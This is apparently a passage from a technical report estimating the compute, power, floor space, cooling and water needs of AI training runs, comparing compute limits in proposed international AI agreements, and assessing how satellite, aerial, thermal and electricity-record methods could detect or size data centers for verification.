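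A follower should be able to skip many of the experiments. MiniMax used a higher share of its compute budget for final runs, which fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges. But Z.ai was also a follower, and its share was close to OpenAI's.

A lab's final training run can shrink while its total research and development compute grows. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

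The latest estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), split OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. In 2024, R&D had the larger share. If final runs still took a tenth of R&D compute in 2025, they accounted for only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total. At the end of that year, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

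Reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, also adds to the footprint because it tends to use chips less efficiently. The model attempts many tasks, software grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800s.

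At 10 percent utilisation, each FLOP takes four times as many chip-days as in the reference run. If a fifth of the reference run's compute budget went to reinforcement learning at that utilisation, the run would need 23.4 million chip-days instead of 14.6 million. Finishing in 100 days would take 350 MW.

Reinforcement learning once used a negligible share of training compute. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of the total. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash kept improving on coding tasks as the company added more reinforcement learning, which gives developers a reason to devote more compute to it.

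Generating training data can also use more compute than training. *It's All Training* (2026) gives an unusually complete breakdown of compute use for a project that trained small models on synthetic text. Generation took 10,804 of the project's 16,044 H100-hours, and training took 4,936. About 60 percent of the total went to exploratory work rather than producing the final data. A limit applied only to the final run would exclude most of the compute used in such a project.

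### Limits in proposed agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would prohibit training runs above a set limit. The table converts these limits into H100s and peak power, using the same assumptions as the reference run.

| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Peak power, 100 days | Peak power, 1 year |
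|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 293 | 0.44 MW | 0.12 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,930 | 4.4 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | 293,000 | 440 MW | 120 MW |

The strictest limit would have prohibited both efficient DeepSeek models, while a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed them but not GPT-4. No run with a published estimate has passed 10^27 FLOP, though GPT-6 Astra came close. Some proposals also regulate smaller runs. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, which three H100s can complete in 100 days, and would prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

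A limit on total FLOP does not restrict the size of a site. Eight hundred H100s can stay within a limit of 10^25 FLOP for most of a year and then exceed it by continuing to run. An inspector therefore has to know what the chips did over the whole period, and whether the work belonged to one run or several.

A limit on FLOP/s restricts how fast a cluster can compute, and therefore how many chips of a given type it can contain. An inspector can check it by counting the chips on a single visit. It also sets a minimum duration for any given run:

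minimum duration = compute budget ÷ (FLOP/s limit × utilisation)

Two of the four proposals also include such a limit. The next table assumes that the limit applies to rated 16-bit speed and that utilisation is 40 percent.

| Proposal | Limit (FLOP/s) | H100s | Peak power | Minimum for the reference run | Minimum for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 | 10,100 | 15 MW | 4.0 years | 7.9 years |
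| Aguirre | 10^20 | 101,000 | 152 MW | 145 days | 289 days |

Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could reach the 10^27 FLOP limit in nine and a half months, which is close to the most efficient run length at present. The proposal by Miotti and colleagues allows only about 1.3×10^26 FLOP a year, so reaching 10^27 would take nearly eight years. In practice, their speed limit is therefore much tighter than their limit on total compute.

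Linked sites could together exceed a speed limit unless the agreement applies the limit to their combined speed. The agreement would also have to specify the number format, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. As chips improve, a given speed takes less power, so a limit of 10^19 FLOP/s allows 15 MW of H100s but only about 10 MW of Blackwell chips.

Neither kind of limit holds capability constant, because as methods improve, a developer can train a better model every year without breaking the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a compute threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that inspectors must monitor a growing amount of compute or start by monitoring a large amount.

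How quickly a compute threshold must fall to keep covering the same capability depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 after 4.9 years if progress is 1.6-fold a year, after 2.1 years at the usual estimate of threefold, and after one year at tenfold. Over those 2.1 years, better hardware would also cut the power needed for a 100-day run at the new limit from 0.44 MW to 0.24 MW.

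## Floor space, cooling equipment and waste heat

The 146,000 H100s of the 100-day reference run would fit in a machine room the size of three or four football pitches. The whole site would be much larger, because it would also need equipment to bring in 220 MW of electricity and remove the same amount of heat.

### Racks and machine rooms

The server racks are a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* recommends four H100 servers per rack, or 32 chips drawing up to 40.8 kW. Every eight of these racks need two more for network switches, storage and management, so ten racks hold 256 chips. At that ratio, the reference run needs about 5,700 racks to finish in 100 days and 1,560 to finish in a year.

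Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* recommends racks 0.8 metres wide and 1.2 metres deep, so 5,700 of them would cover about 5,500 square metres. The room must be several times larger because the racks stand in rows, with aisles that bring cold air to the front and carry hot air away from the back. Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters*, a manufacturer's plan for a small data center, puts 110 racks in a room of 415 square metres and 32 in a room of 159 square metres. That is 4 to 5 square metres per rack, the range used in the table for the reference run.

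| Hardware | Power per computing rack | Racks, 100 days | Machine room, 100 days | Racks, 1 year | Machine room, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, two servers per rack | 20 kW | 10,300 | 41,000–51,000 m² | 2,800 | 11,000–14,000 m² |
| H100, four servers per rack | 41 kW | 5,700 | 23,000–29,000 m² | 1,560 | 6,200–7,800 m² |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 130 kW | 2,000 | 8,000–10,000 m² | 550 | 2,200–2,800 m² |

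The first two rows describe the same servers. Nvidia calls two H100 servers per rack the practical maximum in an air-cooled data center unless the data center was designed for much higher density. Putting four in a rack nearly halves the floor space of the room, but the servers release the same heat. Schneider Electric's two rooms show the same effect. The first mixes ordinary racks with AI racks and has 2.0 MW of IT power. The second contains only dense AI equipment and has 1.8 MW, so it produces 90 percent as much heat on 38 percent of the floor space.

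The Blackwell row relies on Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, a plan for a 7 MW site with 3,456 chips. The chips fill 48 racks, and another 60 racks hold network equipment, storage and cables. Supermicro lists a 72-chip computing rack that draws 125 to 135 kW and is only 0.6 metres wide and 1.07 metres deep. It releases almost five times as much heat per square metre of floor as a full H100 rack. On this hardware, the 100-day run would use about 128 MW of IT power instead of 183 MW because the chips are more efficient, not because they are packed closely.

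Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also holds 72 chips, and Nvidia gives its maximum design power as 227 kW. According to Nvidia's preliminary specifications, each chip performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, about four times the H100's rating. The 100-day run would need about 500 of these racks instead of 890 Blackwell computing racks, but the power draw would fall only from 116 MW to 114 MW.

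Training in 8-bit numbers would produce much less heat, because Nvidia rates a Rubin chip as 4.4 times faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. A run entirely in 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation would need only 115 computing racks drawing 26 MW. This estimate is optimistic because some steps still need more than 8 bits.

The H100 figures may be slightly low. The components Nvidia lists for a cluster of 1,016 H100s add up to 1.42 kW of peak IT power per chip, compared with the 1.25 kW assumed for the reference run. At that power and a PUE of 1.2, the 100-day site would need 249 MW instead of 220 MW.

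Developers pack chips closely mainly so that the chips can exchange data quickly. In Nvidia's H100 design, no cable in the main network may be longer than 50 metres, which limits how far apart the racks can stand. If a building can't cool four servers per rack, its owner can spread the servers over more racks, which takes more floor space.

### The land around the machine room

In Schneider Electric's plan, the two machine rooms take up 574 of the data center's 3,060 square metres, or 19 percent. OpenAI's Abilene site seems to have a similar ratio. One of its buildings covers 45,000 square metres. An eighth of the site's planned 400,000 chips would need about 1,560 racks in Vertiv's layout, and at 4 to 5 square metres each, those racks would fill about a sixth of the building.

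Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three kinds of outdoor equipment that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Rows of diesel generators beside the building provide backup power. A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid. In the United States, the substation usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top, while in China a building often covers it.

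Some of this equipment is spare. Schneider Electric's plan has a peak power of 6.25 MW but includes 10 MW of power supply equipment, so that the site can keep running if some of the equipment fails. Vertiv's plan has eight chillers but needs only six. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* cites plans for 238 backup generators at one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic. The largest sites increasingly have less backup power than they use at peak, so the generators alone are an unreliable measure of a site's size.

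Some developers also generate their main power supply on site. Abilene has natural gas turbines, which let it start operating before the grid could supply all its power. Since nearly every site eventually connects to the grid, on-site turbines usually need land in addition to the substation's.

Epoch AI measured the land at several sites using satellite images, photographs and blueprints. The table combines its areas for two of these sites, Colossus and Abilene, with the peak power figures used earlier. It uses the 300 MW that xAI expected Colossus to draw with 200,000 chips, and 147 MW for each of Abilene's eight buildings.

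| Site | Peak power | Main buildings | Whole site | Building area per MW | Site area per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | 300 MW | 0.07 km² | 0.39 km² | 240 m² | 1,300 m² |
| Abilene, Texas (as planned) | 1,180 MW | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 310 m² | 3,000 m² |

The buildings take up 18 percent of the land at Colossus and 10 percent at Abilene. At these ratios, the 100-day reference run would need 53,000 to 67,000 square metres of buildings on 0.29 to 0.66 square kilometres of land. The one-year run would need 15,000 to 18,000 square metres of buildings on 0.08 to 0.18 square kilometres.

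Building area is a better guide to the minimum footprint than site area. Developers with plenty of cheap land have little reason to use it sparingly, and some of the cleared land at a new site is used only during construction. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometres, three times the area of the Abilene site. However, Epoch AI's measurements leave out infrastructure farther away, such as a power plant that supplies the site through an adjacent substation.

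Koopmanschap and Barten use roughly 2,000 square metres for a 10 MW facility. Estimates based on the two large sites are 2,400 to 3,100 square metres, and scaling up Schneider Electric's plan gives an estimate of 4,900. Two thousand square metres is therefore possible for a dense building, but near the low end. A building that size would be unremarkable, since it is about as big as a large supermarket.

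### Why electricity becomes heat

A site drawing 220 MW releases practically 220 MW of heat. Chips do no mechanical work, and resistance in their wires and transistors turns the current's energy into heat. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) attributes most of this heat to transistors switching. Moving data between chips and memory releases more, as does current leaking through the transistors. Fans and pumps move air and water, but friction soon turns that motion into heat. The finished model leaves the site as data, which carries almost no energy.

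The cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as the chips produce it. In Schneider Electric's plan, 28 cubic metres of stored chilled water can cool the equipment for only five minutes after a power failure, and the chillers take up to three minutes to restart.

Generating 220 MW on site with simple gas turbines would release another 330 to 440 MW of heat, because they convert only about a third to two fifths of their fuel's energy into electricity. Most of that heat leaves through the exhaust stack and needs no cooling plant.

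### Water and air

A site can get rid of heat by evaporating water or by warming air. It takes about 2.45 megajoules (MJ) to evaporate a kilogram of water. One megawatt is one MJ per second, or 86,400 MJ a day, so

water evaporated per MW = 86,400 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 35,000 kg, or 35 cubic metres, a day

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kilojoules (kJ), so warming it by 15 °C takes 18 kJ. One megawatt is 1,000 kJ per second, so

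air moved per MW = 1,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 55 cubic metres a second

The table applies both figures to three levels of peak power.

| Peak power | Duration of reference run | Water, if all the heat goes into evaporation | Air, if all the heat goes into warming it by 15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 MW | 100 days | 7,700 m³ a day | 12,100 m³ a second |
| 60 MW | 1 year | 2,100 m³ a day | 3,300 m³ a second |
| 10 MW | 6 years | 350 m³ a day | 550 m³ a second |

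Over a longer run, the site evaporates less water each day, but the total stays at about 770,000 cubic metres. These figures assume that the site always draws its peak power. If it averaged three quarters of the peak, the 100-day site would evaporate 5,800 cubic metres a day.

Nvidia's documents agree fairly well with the air calculation. They give the usual rise in air temperature across H100 servers as 14 to 17 °C (25 to 30 °F), which implies an airflow of 50 to 60 cubic metres a second per megawatt. Nvidia's general minimum airflow is higher, at 74 cubic metres a second per megawatt, at which the air would warm by only about 11 °C.

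The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors because it needs so much air. If air moves through it at 5 metres a second, a 220 MW site needs openings totalling 2,400 square metres, and a 10 MW site needs 110 square metres. Ordinary wall vents would be far too small for the larger site.

Actual water use is usually well below the evaporation figure. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center in the United States uses 725 cubic metres of water a day on site, assuming it draws 55 percent of its capacity on average. Removing all the heat from that load by evaporation would take about 1,900 cubic metres a day, 2.7 times as much. The estimate is an average across cooling methods, some of which evaporate little or no water.

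Sites that do rely on evaporation need extra water because evaporation leaves behind minerals that would form hard scale. Operators therefore drain some of the mineral-rich water and replace it, a process called blowdown. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, blowdown adds a third to the water use, bringing the 220 MW site to about 10,000 cubic metres a day. According to figures released in 2025, Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons of the city's water in a year, which is about 3,700 cubic metres a day, or 29 percent of the city's total.

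### Cooling towers, chillers and dry coolers

A cooling tower spreads warm water over a large surface while fans draw air past it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water flows back to collect more heat. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates from the size of the fans that the seven towers can remove 210 MW of heat, and a permit gives almost the same capacity. Seven towers like these could nearly meet the cooling needs of the 100-day reference run. According to the permit, the towers can circulate about 9 cubic metres of water a second. At full load, they would need to evaporate only about 1 percent of it.

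Like a refrigerator, an air-cooled chiller uses a compressor to move heat, in this case from the data center's water into a refrigerant. Fans then blow outside air over the refrigerant's coils. The chiller evaporates no water, but one vendor estimates that water-cooled systems may use as little as half the electricity. Air-cooled equipment also takes up more space. Each chiller in Vertiv's plan can remove 1.48 MW of heat, so the 220 MW site would need about 125 to 150 chillers of that size, not counting spares. The 60 MW site would need 34 to 41, and the 10 MW site six or seven. Satellite images of Abilene show rows of air-cooled chillers around the buildings, each chiller with 24 fans.

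Liquid cooling inside the racks changes how heat reaches this equipment, but not the amount of heat. Cooling a 130 kW rack with air alone would take 7 cubic metres of air a second, blowing through the front of the rack at more than 5 metres a second. Water that warms by 10 °C, as in Schneider Electric's plan, removes the same heat at only 3 litres a second. Most racks still need some air cooling. A GB300 rack from Lenovo, for example, releases 118 kW into liquid and 18 kW into the room.

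Newer racks are easier to cool because they can run on warmer water. Vera Rubin racks are entirely liquid-cooled and accept water at 45 °C. Outside air is nearly always colder than that, so a dry cooler, essentially a large radiator with fans, can do much of the cooling without a compressor or evaporation. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona would need it for much of the year and chillers in the hottest weather. Dry coolers save water and electricity, but they still have to move the same large volumes of air.

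### How the equipment changes with size

Smaller sites can use cooling equipment common on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes of facility with data from a 2018 survey of American commercial buildings.

| Facility | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
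| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of all kinds: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a row of them would look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, because towers usually serve much larger buildings.

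Recent designs weaken the link between a site's size and the type of cooling equipment it uses. Vertiv's 7 MW plan uses chillers that can switch to outside air when it is cold enough. Schneider Electric's *7392 kW, Tier III, ANSI, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB200)* uses fluid coolers, which are similar to dry coolers but use water to help on hot days. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers for buildings of 147 MW each. An inspector therefore can't assume that a 10 MW site will have cooling towers. The amount of cooling equipment relative to building size is a better guide, since a 2,000-square-metre building seldom needs six large chillers.

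Amazon's standard data center is an exception even to that guide, because it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser.

A 1 MW site has long, box-shaped chillers on the roof or beside the building, similar to those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. It can power about 670 H100s at 1.5 kW each. These would take 60 years to complete the reference run, but about five months for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

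A 100 kW facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Vertiv sells one that has two to six cooling units between the racks, with condensers outside. At this size, heat is now the limit rather than space, because a single GB200 rack draws more than 100 kW and occupies less than a square metre of floor. The container could power 67 H100s, which would complete 2.3×10^23 FLOP in 100 days, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

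## What outside sensors detect at different power levels

The site for a 100-day reference run would cover 29 to 66 hectares and be clearly visible even in free satellite images. A 100 kW container looks like any other container with an air conditioner. The smallest site an outside inspector can expect to detect lies between these sizes and depends on the task. Estimating the power of a known site is easiest, and researchers do it routinely. Finding an undeclared site is harder. Showing that a site's chips are training a model is harder still, and outside sensors help little with that.

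### What satellite photographs show

Most satellite images are photographs taken in visible and near-infrared sunlight. The detail an analyst can recognise depends on the pixel size, which is the width of ground one pixel covers. The table draws on Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers and on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, in which a professional imagery analyst examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis.

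| Pixel size | Typical source | What an analyst can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites | Land clearing, new buildings, roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Data halls, substations, generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or finer | The sharpest commercial satellites, aircraft | The number of fans on each cooling unit |

A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image and about 18 pixels wide in an image with 30 cm resolution. The fans on air-cooled chillers are much smaller, so an analyst can count them only in the sharpest images.

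### The 10 MW result

The most specific published figure for the smallest detectable site is 10 MW. It comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

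Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, so it is hard to judge the classifier's perfect score on them. If it recognised 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. If it recognised 100 out of 100, the upper limit would be 3 percent. Missing all four small sites is weak evidence too, because a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range.

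They also do not report the classifier's false-alarm rate, which determines whether it could be used to search a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, running it on a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms to check. That is at least seven times the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide, according to the 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

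Clymer's sample consisted of sites with known capacities, so the test measured whether a program could recognise a data center in a picture of one, which is easier than finding one in an unknown place. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single open study. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish a lower limit. Greater effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

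Koopmanschap and Barten rate three detection methods at four site sizes. Clymer's test supports the satellite ratings, while the other ratings are judgements about how unusual a site's appearance or power use would be. The last column adds the amount of computation each site could perform in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aerial survey | Electricity records | FLOP in 100 days |
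|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Works | Work | 3.4×10^26 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Works | Partly work | 3.4×10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly works | Partly work | 3.4×10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fails | Fail | 3.4×10^23 |

These ratings assume that nobody is hiding the site, and deliberate concealment makes all of them less reliable.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run larger than GPT-4's in 100 days, and satellite images should reveal the site. A site with 1,000 could complete a run as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but its chillers would look like those of a hospital or supermarket. Satellites could help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because reaching it in 100 days takes 440 MW of H100s. Reaching a limit of 10^25 FLOP in that time takes only 4.4 MW, which is in the range Clymer's sample did not cover.

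The table assumes about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which fits Blackwell hardware but is too low for less efficient chips. A site just under 10 MW could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents if it used Blackwell chips, but only 4,000 if it used Huawei's 910Cs. If efficiency improves by 33 percent a year, the computing capacity that fits under 10 MW will double about every two and a half years.

### Searching for an undeclared site

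The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about satellite photographs than Koopmanschap and Barten. It considered only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and concluded that photographs are poorly suited to finding even these from scratch because the buildings may look too generic. It also says automated detection is still mostly conceptual. The two assessments are compatible if Koopmanschap and Barten are judging how well a data center can be recognised in a given image, while the Federation is judging a search of a whole country without a lead.

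Cost is one obstacle to searching a whole country with satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing the 8 million square kilometres of the contiguous United States once would cost at least $120 million. A government could afford that or use its own satellites, and it could start with land near high-voltage lines. Cloudy regions would take longer to photograph.

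Epoch AI narrows its search using leads such as company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through images of the county for large areas of freshly cleared land. They found suitable buildings and confirmed the discovery by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They occasionally find sites by accident, as when they searched a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of a Meta data center and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

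On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten used earlier data, counted chips instead of computing capacity, and put the share at 15 percent of 20.2 million chips.

The missing half may still be detectable. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its coverage is less complete below about 100 MW, and it warns that the many smaller sites could together have significant computing capacity. Outside the United States, it includes somewhat smaller sites for geographic balance. A site hosting a 60 MW training run therefore might or might not be on Epoch AI's list.

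Chip sales offer a separate check on what the survey has missed. Of the 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest undeclared cluster. The bound is loose, since the 100-day reference run needs only 146,000 H100s.

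### Watching a site being built

Photographs are most useful during construction, when changes are large and outdoors. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an inspector has many chances to notice one. Photographs of the open foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans, which no later photograph can show.

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite monitoring at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a 100 MW data center with 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024 shows two construction yards, five months before Khazna announced the project. When Khazna said in October that it had broken ground, a Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed it.

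Khazna said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But Khazna also first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it was giving December 2026 for the first phase. A verification regime that relied on company announcements would have put the site's opening more than a year too early.

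### Other sites that look similar

Warehouses and data centers both typically have large flat roofs. The Federation of American Scientists suggests distinguishing them by looking at the edges of the building, where a warehouse has trucks and loading areas and a data center has generators and cooling units. Substations are a less reliable sign because they may serve neighbouring factories or homes.

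An analyst who has ruled out warehouses still has many ordinary data centers to sort through. In the 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, with 70 percent confidence. The range is probably too low because it omits many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers exceeded 0.1 MW.

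The numbers have since grown. In the year to April 2025, at least 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies use, were operating in the United States alone. Together they used an estimated 68 to 99 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of 19 to 28 MW each. Epoch AI's list of AI data centers has only 99 entries.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI data centers because they also consist of chips, power equipment and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW, more than the reference run would need if it lasted a year, and the largest reach 500 MW.

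### Estimating the power of a known site

Once Epoch AI has located a site, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment. Its researchers compiled specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They identify the type in a satellite image, count the units and fans, and calculate

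IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, so it lies between 1 and the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Peak PUE is a site's maximum total power divided by its maximum IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

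The seven towers at Google's building in Omaha, for example, can remove about 210 MW of heat. If the overhead is 1.2, the computing hardware can draw 175 MW and the whole building 210 MW. If the overhead is 1, the figures are 210 MW and 252 MW. These figures are capacities, so the building may be drawing less.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner operates the equipment. Actual errors have been smaller. In two cases, Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity and found that its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. This test favors the model because Epoch AI had used the same reference data to adjust it. Epoch AI's more cautious figure, that estimates are within a factor of 1.4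 about 80 percent of the time, is better for planning.

The 100-day reference run needs 183 MW of IT power, and a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 131 to 256 MW. That could power 105,000 to 205,000 H100s, which could complete 3.6×10^26 to 7.0×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. An inspector could distinguish such a site from one a tenth of its size, but could not tell whether it had exceeded a limit of 5×10^26 FLOP.

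Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the result was implausible, but a smaller error of the same kind could go unnoticed.

Using several independent sources makes such mistakes less likely. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, based on cooling equipment, chips and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits often list the number and capacity of backup generators, though plans can change.

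The Federation of American Scientists compared several kinds of evidence for the power capacity of xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The estimate from the substations was closer. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them, and a third looked about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for 150 MW more. The substation estimate worked because the utility had already published a figure for a similar substation nearby.

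### Aerial survey

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side. A flight that campaigners commissioned in March 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, while the company's permits covered 15. The Federation of American Scientists says satellite images could have shown the same thing. Its analyst counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, by which time xAI had permission for 15 permanent turbines.

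The extra detail may help with sites of around 1 MW, where Koopmanschap and Barten rate aerial survey above satellites. But a sharper image of a common type of chiller does not show what it is cooling, and they cite no test on a site of that size. Aircraft also need permission to enter a country's airspace, so they are better suited to examining a suspicious site in a cooperating country than to searching for one elsewhere.

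### Thermal images

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so unlike a photograph, it can show whether equipment is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started operating.

The British company SatVu takes thermal images from orbit with pixels 3.5 metres wide, each image covering 16 square kilometres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which substations and cooling units under load appear warmer than idle ones. The company says such images can reveal, days or weeks before the owner announces it, that a site has started operating.

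SatVu, which sells thermal images, produced the Rockdale image as a demonstration and does not compare it with metered power. The image also does not establish the smallest site that could be detected, because the mine was already known and is one of the largest in the United States. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that SatVu plans to monitor steelworks, cement kilns and oil and gas sites in the same way. Any of these could cause a false alarm if an inspector searched for heat alone.

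It is also difficult to estimate a site's power from thermal images. At ordinary temperatures, each extra degree adds about 6 watts of radiation per square metre of surface. A 2,000-square-metre roof that was 10 °C warmer than its neighbours would radiate an extra 0.12 MW, about 1 percent of the heat from a 10 MW site. Most of the rest would leave as warm or moist air, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use. Sunlight can warm a dark roof by more than 10 °C, so night images are easier to interpret. Clouds block thermal radiation as well as visible light.

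Better evidence may soon come from SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, which launched on 30 March 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported in June that it had entered commercial service. The Federation of American Scientists expects 3.5-metre images to show useful details of data centers but left analysing them to future studies. Until someone tests the images on sites of known power, including small ones, a verification regime should use them only to check whether a known site is active.

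### Electricity records

Utility records show how much power a building uses, so no one has to infer it from the equipment. Data centers use a lot of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can therefore spot a large, steady load even if the building looks ordinary.

The 100-day reference run's 220 MW load would be hard to overlook. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare 6 MW, the power for about 5,000 H100s, to the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and they think a load that size is probably too small to help find secret data centers. At the same rate, 220 MW would supply about 200,000 homes.

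Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking which other customers use power in the same pattern. At 10 MW, a utility would notice the load, but it could belong to a smelter, chip factory, paper mill, chemical plant, crypto mine or large hospital. At 1 MW, the candidates include hotels, supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The United States has millions of commercial customers in the size range that includes 100 kW, so a steady load of that size does not stand out.

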